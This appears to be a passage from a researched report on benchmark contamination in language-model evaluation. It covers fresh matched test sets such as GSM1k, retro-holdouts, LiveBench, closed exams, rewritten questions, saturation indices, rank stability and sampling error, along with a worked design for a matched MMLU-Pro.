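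The team checked in three ways whether the new problems matched GSM8K. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models trained on text older than GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because one of them, GPT-2 XL, got less than 1% of either set right, which is too few to show a difference in difficulty.

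GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest, because the models it compared date from 2024 or earlier. The largest drop was 8 points, while the scores of the leading models of the time hardly changed. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k, and Claude 3 Opus scored two points higher on GSM1k. The table's last column comes from a second run with a different prompt, which used solved examples from outside GSM8K.

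| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop with the other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

Changing the prompt reduced the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct by almost four points and increased Gemini's by three. It also raised DeepSeek-Math's score on GSM8K itself from 18.7% to 76.0%, probably because the scoring script could not read many of its answers in the first format. A single run that shows a drop of two or three points, or no drop, is therefore only weak evidence about exposure.

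Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the small drops among leading models. These models may be able to solve the problems whether or not they have seen them, or their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully. The researchers lean towards the first, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company seems unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

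Memorised text does not explain all of the drops. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd assigned the text a relatively low probability and still lost 7 points. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded solution steps, and this training may have passed on information about GSM8K's solutions. Developers can also raise their score on a benchmark by choosing whichever version of a model does best on it.

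### Retro-holdouts

A retro-holdout is a matched fresh set that has also passed statistical tests of similarity to the original. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, made one for part of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. They wrote each new question by hand, using a randomly drawn old question as a template. They accepted the set only when four tests all failed to find a significant difference:

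- Models older than TruthfulQA had to score about the same on both sets.
- A small language model, BERT, trained to tell old questions from new ones, had to do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing.
- Questions in the new set had to resemble one another in meaning about as much as those in the old set did.
- People who saw two old questions and a new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They managed it 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.

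Some of the 20 models compared scored as much as 16 points higher on the public questions. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 11.1 for GPT-4, so even leading models seemed to have gained from exposure on this test.

However, passing the tests does not prove that the sets are equally hard. One of the older models, Davinci-002, had a difference of −3.3 points with a margin of 8 points either way, so a moderate difference in difficulty could have gone unnoticed. Weak models may also score about the same on both sets even when the difference in difficulty matters for strong ones. Haimes and colleagues compare this to a young child who takes two mathematics exams and scores about the same on both, even though one includes university questions.

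TruthfulQA was written first and could use the best-known misconceptions, so a second set of questions may have to use more obscure ones. A strong model would then do better on the original even if it had never seen those questions, because ordinary web pages debunk famous misconceptions more often.

The same tests also raised doubts about GSM1k. Haimes and colleagues ran them on the 50 problems that Scale AI had published. A trained classifier could distinguish these from GSM8K problems slightly but significantly better than chance, although people could barely tell them apart. The 50 problems may not represent the full set, and a difference in wording does not necessarily affect difficulty.

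Nobody appears to have published a set of fresh questions matched to MMLU-Pro. MMLU-CF is modeled on the older MMLU, and the textbook questions that Islam and colleagues compared with MMLU-Pro cover only machine learning and finance.

### Dated questions

A question that first appeared in June can't be in training data that ends in May. If a model does much better on questions from before its training cut-off than on later ones, exposure is a likely cause. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found such a drop on Codeforces programming problems. Among problems from before the cut-off, models also did better on those with more copies on GitHub.

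LiveBench applies this idea to a whole benchmark. It had 1,000 questions in 2024, many of them based on recent competitions, news articles and research abstracts. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the questions, so the whole test changes roughly every six months. The team publishes new questions only after a month, which keeps the latest sixth private. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers support claims of record scores, the benchmark has since grown from 18 tasks to 21.

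Keeping the questions fresh takes constant work. In 2024, White and colleagues planned to limit the leaderboard to 50 models and run them on about 200 questions a month. Outside testers may also have to update their code. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench*, a documentation page for a testing tool, says an update with a new type of task might break the scoring code.

Replacing questions also makes scores hard to compare over time. The team replaces the oldest and easiest tasks first, so 60% on one edition may require more ability than 60% on an earlier one. For a fair comparison, every model must take the same edition, and even then their training cut-offs may differ. If updates stop, models trained later may have seen every question, as with any public test. LiveMathematicianBench, which turns new mathematics papers into multiple-choice questions each month, lists its last update as 23 March 2026.

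Fresh questions suit tests of skill better than tests of knowledge. One LiveBench task is to correct spelling mistakes in a recent abstract, which requires no knowledge of the new research. Most MMLU-Pro questions cover established knowledge in subjects such as law, medicine and physics, so a new question may closely resemble one already online. A question about a discovery made last month would avoid this problem, but it would test something the model had no chance to learn.

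### Closed test sets

An evaluator can keep the questions secret and publish only the scores. This prevents copies from spreading across the web, but testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues sent GSM1k problems to such companies. They believed that companies do not usually train on these requests, but held back some finished problems in case they were wrong. If a model later does better on the problems they sent than on those they held back, the sent problems have probably leaked.

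Repeated testing also leaks information even when nobody sees the questions. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a hidden exam of 1,000 questions and releases the one with the highest score. Each version has a true accuracy of 80%, and for any two versions, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions. The best score will be about 1.3 points too high on average because of luck. Evaluators can prevent this by limiting each developer to one scored attempt or by using a new sample of questions each time.

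Keeping questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking for wrong answer keys. Researchers found MMLU's errors by reading its questions. One compromise is to publish half of the exam, as MMLU-CF's developers did. Haimes and colleagues suggest regularly comparing scores on the two parts and retiring the exam once the gap is significant, though they say this is a heavy burden for whoever maintains it.

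### Questions written by models

Models can write questions much faster than people, but people still have to check them. In the project by Islam and colleagues, the machine-learning expert found errors in 3% of a random sample, and the finance expert found none. The experts spent 118 hours checking this sample and a second one, at about 24 minutes a problem, or roughly 300 problems in total. Samples of this size can't rule out an error rate of a few percent in the finance exams.

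Repetitive questions are harder to avoid. The pipeline gave the question-writing model its earlier questions from the same chapter, told it not to repeat them, and then filtered out near-duplicates. Even so, the easy and medium questions in early trials mostly tested definitions and did little to distinguish the models, so Islam and colleagues kept only the hard ones. The resulting exam may be useful, but it can't serve as a matched copy of an exam with a normal range of difficulty.

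### Rewriting the old questions

Rewriting existing questions costs less than writing new ones. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking* puts the cost of GPQA's 448 questions at over $120,000, or about $268 each. The researchers tested 20 ways of rewriting questions on ten models and five benchmarks, and measured the fidelity and resistance of each. Fidelity is the share of questions on which a model that hasn't seen them gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite. Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the originals.

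They exposed the models to the benchmark either lightly, in one pass mixed with other examples, or heavily, in three passes on the benchmark alone. The table gives some of the MMLU results.

| Change to the questions | Fidelity | Resistance, light exposure | Resistance, heavy exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Synonyms | 93.5% | 88.8% | 85.9% |
| Translation into French | 80.1% | 88.8% | 86.3% |
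| Six changes combined | 68.6% | 90.1% | 88.9% |
| New question in a similar style | 69.6% | 91.2% | 89.3% |
| New question on related basic facts | 65.5% | 97.1% | 96.5% |

None of the rewrites meant to preserve a question's meaning resisted exposure significantly better than the original questions on every benchmark. Small edits kept fidelity high but barely improved resistance. Larger edits improved resistance a little on some benchmarks but considerably reduced fidelity. Rewrites that changed the meaning resisted exposure best, but they were different questions. In one case, GPT-4 or a similar model turned a question about the products of a simple chemical reaction into one comparing that reaction with others of its type.

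Some rewrites also make the answer key wrong. One rewrite of a TruthfulQA question about the voting age set it in the United States, so the original answer no longer applied. When a model writes a completely new question, it also has to supply the answer, and some of those answers were wrong.

The new questions' low fidelity matters less than it might seem, because estimating inflation requires the two sets to be equally hard on average, which fidelity does not measure. If a model gets 70% right on each of two unrelated exams, its results will match on 58% of randomly paired questions (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The fidelity figures of 65–70% are not far above that, as expected if the questions really are new.

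Resistance has a similar problem because it counts any change in a model's results. After light exposure, results changed on 8.8% of new questions in a similar style, compared with 11.8% of the originals. The models could not have memorised those new questions, so much of the change may come from practice with the format or from side effects of the training.

### Whether secrecy prevents saturation

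An exam can also lose its value through saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks to find out what predicts this. They measured saturation with an index that compares the gap between the best score, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, with the standard error of that gap, *SE*:

*S* = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*)²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. For 29 of the benchmarks, it was at least 0.7, which the team calls high or very high saturation. In a joint analysis, the most consistent predictors were a benchmark's age and its number of questions, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. The trend with age alone was weak and not statistically significant, with an average index of 0.51 for the newest group and 0.60 for the oldest.

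The effect of a benchmark's size is partly built into the index, since a longer test has a smaller standard error. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. If the best model scores 90% on MMLU-Pro and the fifth best scores 89%, the index is 0.94 (very high saturation) with the square root, but 0.002 (very low) with the full 12,032 questions. When the team used the full count for all 60 benchmarks, the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% remained in the same category of saturation.

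A study of 56 public and four private benchmarks found no meaningful difference in saturation between the two groups and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But with only four private benchmarks, even finding that none of them were saturated would have been inconclusive. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated whether or not they are public, four private ones would all be unsaturated about 7% of the time by chance.

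The finding also doesn't show whether scores are inflated, so it can't show whether hiding an exam keeps its scores meaningful, which is the reason to hide it. Models can saturate a hidden exam by learning the subject, and their high scores are then correct. GPT-4o scored 92.9% on GSM1k, which left little room for improvement, even though it could not have seen the problems.

### A specification for a matched MMLU-Pro

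A matched fresh version of MMLU-Pro would start from a random sample of its questions, with the same mix of subjects and sources. For each sampled question, a specialist would write a new one at the same level that tests a different fact or method and takes about as many steps to solve. The new question would have the same number of options and use only knowledge available when MMLU-Pro appeared. A second specialist would solve it without seeing the answer key.

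The writers would also have to repeat two steps in which MMLU-Pro's designers used models. The first was to remove the MMLU questions that most of eight small models could answer. Haimes and colleagues could not reproduce a similar filter for part of TruthfulQA because the version of GPT-3 it used was no longer available. MMLU-Pro's eight filter models are open, so a tester with copies could still run them on the new exam-style questions. The match would be imperfect because those models may have seen some of the MMLU questions in training. The second step was to write distractors, many of which came from GPT-4-Turbo. Human-written ones might be easier or harder to reject, so a model outside the comparison should write the new distractors and specialists should check them.

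Haimes and colleagues advise copying an exam's mistakes as well as its style when writing new questions to compare with it. Having specialists check the old and new questions in the same way and remove the faulty ones would be simpler. If more of the old questions than the new ones had wrong answer keys, models would lose more points on the old set, which could hide score inflation.

People trained in each subject would answer the old and new questions in random order, without web access and without knowing which were which, so that difficulty could be matched without using the tested models. Older models would be little help, because even the largest GPT-3 model answered less than half of MMLU correctly, and MMLU is easier than MMLU-Pro.

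If these people get about 60% right and give 5,000 answers on each set, the difference between their two scores has a standard error of about 1 point. If scores follow a standard logistic model, a small difference in difficulty changes a score in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of right answers. One point at 60% therefore corresponds to about 0.37 points for a model at 90%. The tester can subtract the estimated difference from the model's gap. This assumes that whatever makes a question hard for people also makes it hard for models, which is the weakest part of the design. Training a classifier to tell the sets apart would help catch differences in style, but not in how obscure the facts are.

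The number of new questions depends on the gap the tester wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap *d* at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be 2.8 times its standard error. If the model answers all 12,032 old questions, the number of new ones is:

*n* = *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) / [(*d*/2.8)² − *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/12,032]

Here *p*₁ is the model's accuracy on the old questions and *p*₂ is its accuracy on the new ones. For a model that scores 90% on the old set and 88% on the new one, *d* is 0.02 and the result is 0.1056 / (0.0000510 − 0.0000075), or about 2,430.

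| Score on old questions | Score on new questions | New questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88% | 2,430 |
| 80% | 78% | 4,550 |
| 70% | 68% | 6,490 |

GSM1k was too small to detect small gaps reliably. With about 1,200 new problems and 1,300 old ones, it had roughly a 30% chance of detecting a real 2-point gap for a model scoring 87%. Detecting a 1-point gap on MMLU-Pro would take about 18,600 new questions for a model scoring 90%, which is more than MMLU-Pro itself contains. For a model scoring 80%, no number of new questions would be enough, because the existing MMLU-Pro questions alone leave too much uncertainty.

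These figures assume that the two sets are equally hard. Including the uncertainty from the human comparison raises the number of questions needed for a model at 90% from 2,430 to about 3,500. At the cost per question of GSM1k or GPQA, they would cost between $520,000 and $940,000. Using old questions as templates might lower the number needed if models tend to do similarly on each old question and its new partner.

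The evaluator would keep the new questions private, run each model once with web search switched off, and use the same prompt for both sets. The evaluator would also hold back a few hundred more questions, without sending them to any company, to check later whether the others had leaked.

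## Whether rankings and trends survive contamination

A contaminated benchmark may still be enough to tell which of two models is better. If exposure to the questions raises every model's score about equally, the comparison holds even though each score is too high. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* argues that defenders and critics of benchmarks have different uses in mind. Defenders want a compass that points to the better model, while critics attack the score as a certificate of what a model can do. The article adds that a compass also needs evidence behind it, because a faulty one can misdirect a whole field.

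### When exposure preserves the order

In the inflation formula, exposure removes a share *cr* of the errors a model would otherwise make. Call this share *q*, and suppose that model A is better than model B, with clean error rates *e*_A and *e*_B. The reported scores put B first if:

*e*_B × (1 − *q*_B) < *e*_A × (1 − *q*_A)

If exposure corrects the same share *q* of both models' errors, their order never changes. If only B gained from exposure, it overtakes A once *q*_B exceeds 1 − *e*_A/*e*_B, where *e* is a model's error rate without exposure. Exposure would have to correct about 9% of B's errors if the clean scores were 90% for A and 89% for B, and half of them if B's clean score were 80%.

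Two models trained on the same number of copies can have different values of *q*. In the experiment by Bordt and colleagues described earlier, the largest model led the smallest by 9.9 points on questions neither had seen. The lead grew to 19.5 points on questions both had seen four times, because the largest model memorised more from each copy. It disappeared on questions seen 144 times, where the smallest model scored 96.5% and the largest 95.4%.

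Commercial models differ in their exposure to benchmark questions as well as in size. Their developers filter training data differently and buy different collections for fine-tuning, and a model trained in 2023 cannot have seen the distractors that MMLU-Pro's designers added in 2024. A tester therefore has to check the assumption that contamination inflates every model's score equally.

### The same models on MMLU and MMLU-CF

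One check is to compare how models rank on an old exam with how they rank on a newer one. The table makes this comparison for eight models from 2024, using Zhao and colleagues' published results for MMLU and the closed half of MMLU-CF.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Drop | Rank on MMLU | Rank on MMLU-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 73.4% | 14.6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 70.4% | 16.1 | 2 | 3 |
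| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.3% | 68.8% | 17.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.3% | 71.6% | 13.7 | 4 | 2 |
| Phi-4 | 84.8% | 67.8% | 17.0 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 82.3% | 63.7% | 18.6 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.8% | 65.5% | 16.3 | 7 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.7% | 64.8% | 13.9 | 8 | 7 |

Four of the 28 pairs formed by the eight models change order. Qwen2.5-72B overtakes GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash overtake Qwen2-72B. Kendall's tau measures agreement between rankings as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A value of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Here tau is 24/28 − 4/28, or about 0.71.

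Luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain these swaps. In each of the four pairs, the gap between the models shifted by 2.3 to 4.7 points from one exam to the other. If one model is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, the standard error of such a shift is only about 0.6 points.

In the full results, which cover 44 models, 64 of the 946 pairs change order, giving a tau of about 0.86. This figure is higher partly because the results include many weak models, which are easy to tell from strong ones. Among pairs within two points of each other on MMLU, 34 of 81 change order, close to the half expected by chance. Among pairs further apart, only 30 of 865 do. Only eight of the pairs that change order are more than five points apart, and six of those include a small Qwen2.5 model whose MMLU score was reported by its developer on a corrected version of the exam.

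A lead of one or two points on MMLU is therefore a poor guide to which model will do better on a similar exam, while a larger lead usually holds. Exposure didn't necessarily cause the swaps in ranking, because MMLU-CF also has harder questions and a different mix of subjects, and some models may do better than others on questions that include "None of the other choices". Agreement between the rankings doesn't prove that exposure was equal either, since the new questions also came from public websites.

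### Hardt's case for rankings

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, is the best-known advocate of judging benchmarks by their rankings. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article for the institute about his book of the same name, he argues that accuracy figures rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but the order of the models often does. He therefore considers rankings the main scientific product of benchmarks.

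His evidence comes largely from image recognition. Models rank in roughly the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the leading ImageNet model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

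In the ImageNot experiment, all the models were trained on the same data. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and Hardt accepts that this threatens the rankings. "A worse model may have simply crammed better for the test," he writes. He therefore doesn't support taking a language-model leaderboard at face value. *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (Quanta Magazine, October 2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

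Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same preparation before the test. He and his colleagues had already tried this on MMLU, in the comparison of older and newer models described earlier.

### Equal preparation before the test

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied this remedy to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. The models came from six families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice and covered language understanding, everyday reasoning, question answering, science, mathematics and medicine.

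The team first ranked the models on each benchmark before fine-tuning them. Then they fine-tuned a separate copy of every model for each benchmark, using that benchmark's practice questions, which made 1,464 fine-tuned models. They trained each copy for five passes through the practice questions at three learning rates, kept the version that did best on a validation set, and ran it on the test questions.

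Benchmarks that measure related abilities should rank models in similar ways. After the fine-tuning, agreement rose for 274 of the 276 possible pairs of the 24 benchmarks, and average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time before the fine-tuning and 88% after it.

| Rankings compared | Tau before fine-tuning | Tau after fine-tuning |
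|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open (questions from web searches) and the others | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics benchmarks with each other | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Medical benchmarks with each other | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Prediction of new text and the benchmarks | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The last row is the most relevant to contamination. The team collected encyclopedia articles, forum posts and research papers from 2025, after all the models had been released, so no model could have memorised them. They then measured how well each model predicted the text. This ranking agreed only moderately with the ordinary benchmark rankings but much better with the rankings after equal preparation.

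Fine-tuning does not seem to have created this order by itself. Ranking base models by how well they predicted the new text before any fine-tuning gave nearly the same order as their benchmark scores afterwards, with an average tau of 0.78. The average was only 0.51 for models already trained to follow instructions, probably because that training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a single common factor explained 70% of the variation in scores before the fine-tuning and 86% after it. They interpret this factor as a model's general potential and suggest that much of the remaining variation in ordinary scores comes from unequal exposure to material related to the tests.

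Alternatively, the fine-tuning may have removed real differences between the models. A model trained heavily on mathematics may really be better at mathematics, and customers will use it as released. Giving competing models the same training makes the benchmarks agree more, but it ranks the models by how good they could become. Zhang and colleagues accept this distinction and recommend ordinary testing for models that are ready for use.

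Equal preparation corrects for unequal practice with a type of question, but a model that has memorised half the test keeps its advantage. Fine-tuning may even revive that advantage, as *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* found with GSM8K.

The results may not carry over to the top of the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, because the 24 benchmarks included neither MMLU nor MMLU-Pro and the models were far weaker than today's leaders. The team also left out six benchmarks because of problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Leaving these out may have made the method look more reliable than it is. The method may also be hard to apply, because many benchmarks have no practice questions and some companies don't easily allow customers to fine-tune their models.

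### Preparing models on the test itself

A variant from March 2026 doesn't need a set of practice questions. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that good practice material is hard to find. MMLU's training questions, for example, are mostly reading comprehension, although the test covers general knowledge. They also found that a small mathematics model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection supplied the 1,000 examples used to fine-tune it.

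Their method has two steps, both using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The first step trains the model on one question with a known answer to teach it the format. In the second, the model answers each test question several times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the one most of its attempts gave. This step uses the test questions but not the answer key. Changing the solved example altered the MATH500 result by less than one point. When the researchers trained models on half the questions, the models scored nearly the same on that half as on the half they hadn't trained on.

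They then used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. After all the models received the same preparation, the lead nearly disappeared. However, the version trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, kept a consistent advantage.

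Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in familiarity with the task. Some of the 27 points may have another cause, because the figures came from different papers, which probably used different test settings.

The method is also unsuitable for detecting memorised answers. A model tends to repeat an answer it has memorised, so that answer will win the vote and earn the reward. If the base model had seen the test questions during pretraining, the preparation could bring out recalled answers and make the base model look as capable as the fine-tuned versions. A tester would still need fresh questions to rule this out.

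### Sampling error at the top

Even with equal exposure, some rankings would mean little because the scores are so close. The highest MMLU-Pro scores that Artificial Analysis reports are 89.8%, 89.5% and 89.5%. If the exam's 12,032 questions are a random sample of all the questions that could have been in it, the standard error of the top score is:

√(0.898 × 0.102 / 12,032) ≈ 0.28 percentage points

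The leader's 95% range therefore runs from about 89.3% to 90.3%, which includes the runners-up's scores. If two models were tested on separate samples, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be 0.39 points, which is larger than the 0.3-point lead.

The comparison is more precise because the models answered the same questions. The standard error of the difference between two models is then roughly √(*d*/12,032), where *d* is the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right. If *d* is 8%, the standard error is 0.26 points, and a 0.3-point lead could easily be luck. The lead would be statistically significant only if *d* were below about 2.8%, so the two models would have to share about 86% of their errors. That is possible if most of the remaining errors come from wrong answer keys, but a reader can't confirm this from the scores alone, and so can't tell these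 models apart even if none of them has seen the questions.

The newer results from Vals AI are a little clearer. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 92.38% and Claude Opus 5 scored 91.59%, a gap of more than two standard errors. Claude Fable 5 scored 91.50%, about 11 questions behind Opus 5, a negligible gap. Vals AI's results page *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists a margin of ±0.28 points for that model's score. This is close to one standard error, so a 95% range would be about twice as wide.

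Exposure to the questions could still explain the clearer lead. The lead would disappear if exposure had corrected about 9% of Fable 5.1's errors and none of Opus 5's.

Test settings also complicate comparisons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 with an option that has an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer any question Fable 5 refuses. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it greatly lowered scores in some fields, including graduate-level science. Those drops are much larger than a gap of a few tenths of a point between leading models.

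Ranking models by score makes the problem worse, because the model in first place is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates its size by repeatedly drawing random samples of a benchmark's questions and ranking the models on each. The paper measures how far the winner's score on a sample exceeds its score on the whole benchmark, then scales the result to the benchmark's full size.

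They applied the method to 14 benchmarks, not including MMLU-Pro, and estimated that luck had raised the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where two models shared the lead at 79.2%, the estimated increase was 0.9 points. The record on that benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points. The samples also gave a range of plausible ranks for each model, and 13 of the 173 models were in a leading group that the test could not put in order.

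This kind of inflation doesn't come from leaked questions, so keeping an exam secret doesn't prevent it. Adding questions reduces it, because the bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. If the top of the MMLU-Pro ranking were equally crowded and the variation between questions were similar, its 12,032 questions would reduce a bias of 0.9 points to about 0.2. That is small for most purposes, but it is two thirds of the 0.3-point lead above.

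### Crowded scores and leaked questions

Models are hard to rank when their scores crowd together near the top of a benchmark, and some researchers link this crowding to training on the questions. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) graded 158 benchmarks using the scores that developers reported for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Each grade gives roughly equal weight to how far apart the scores are (discrimination), how much room they have left to rise (anti-saturation), and how many capable models report a result (impact). MMLU-Pro ranked 57th and the original MMLU 126th.

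The index is a reasonable guide to which tests can still separate models. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, the middle 80% of reported scores span about 14 points, so the test still distinguishes many models, though it can't rank the leaders. But none of the three measures contains information about whether a model has seen the questions.

Zhu and colleagues treat the use of test data in training as one reason scores approach the maximum. They also suggest that two coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP, have low anti-saturation scores because training and evaluation practice has largely absorbed such tasks. But these scores don't favor that explanation over the possibility that models have become good at writing short programs, since either would leave little room for improvement on the tests.

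Leaks could improve a benchmark's grade. Suppose five models all score 80%, and two of them then train on the questions and reach 90%. The scores are further apart, so the discrimination measure goes up, although the new differences come entirely from exposure. The higher scores would also lower the anti-saturation measure, so the overall grade could rise or fall.

Models also score close together on tests that have no answer key to leak. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two models' replies and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other on its rating scale. Under the usual rating formula, the highest of the four would win only about 53% of its matchups with the lowest. Developers can tune their models to please voters, but the models have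 no answers to memorise, so they are probably close in ability. Close scores on MMLU-Pro are therefore weak evidence of contamination.

### Evidence for the trend from other tests

A trend compares older models with newer ones, which are especially likely to differ in their exposure to the questions and their preparation for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice with the question type explained most of newer models' seven-point lead on MMLU over older models trained with the same amount of compute. Testers therefore need evidence from other tests to tell whether a rise in MMLU-Pro scores reflects better models.

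The *AI Index Report* gives the example of a 30-point gain in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, also shows a rapid rise. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored 150.5 (uncertainty range 147.4 to 157.3), and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 161.3 (158.4 to 170.3). The ranges don't overlap, so the improvement is unlikely to be noise.

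If MMLU-Pro scores rise along with results on many other tests, a leak of MMLU-Pro's questions can't be the whole explanation. But many of the other tests are public too, so exposure could have raised several scores together. Agreement between tests is also weak evidence that the scores are accurate, because if every model's MMLU-Pro score were five points too high, the benchmark's correlation with any other test would be the same.

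Success on unpublished problems is better evidence of capability, because a model can't have memorised them. GPT-4o, for example, solved about 93% of the newly written GSM1k problems, so its skill at school mathematics did not depend on having seen the questions.

That result is much weaker evidence about MMLU-Pro, because skill at school mathematics only indirectly indicates knowledge of law or history. It also can't be extended to other models with similar MMLU-Pro scores, since one model may reach a given score through knowledge and another partly through recall. The GSM1k comparison covers only models from 2024 or earlier, so it can't show whether the later rise in MMLU-Pro scores reflects a real gain in capability. To measure that, testers would have to give old and new models the same unpublished questions in MMLU-Pro's subjects and at its level of difficulty.
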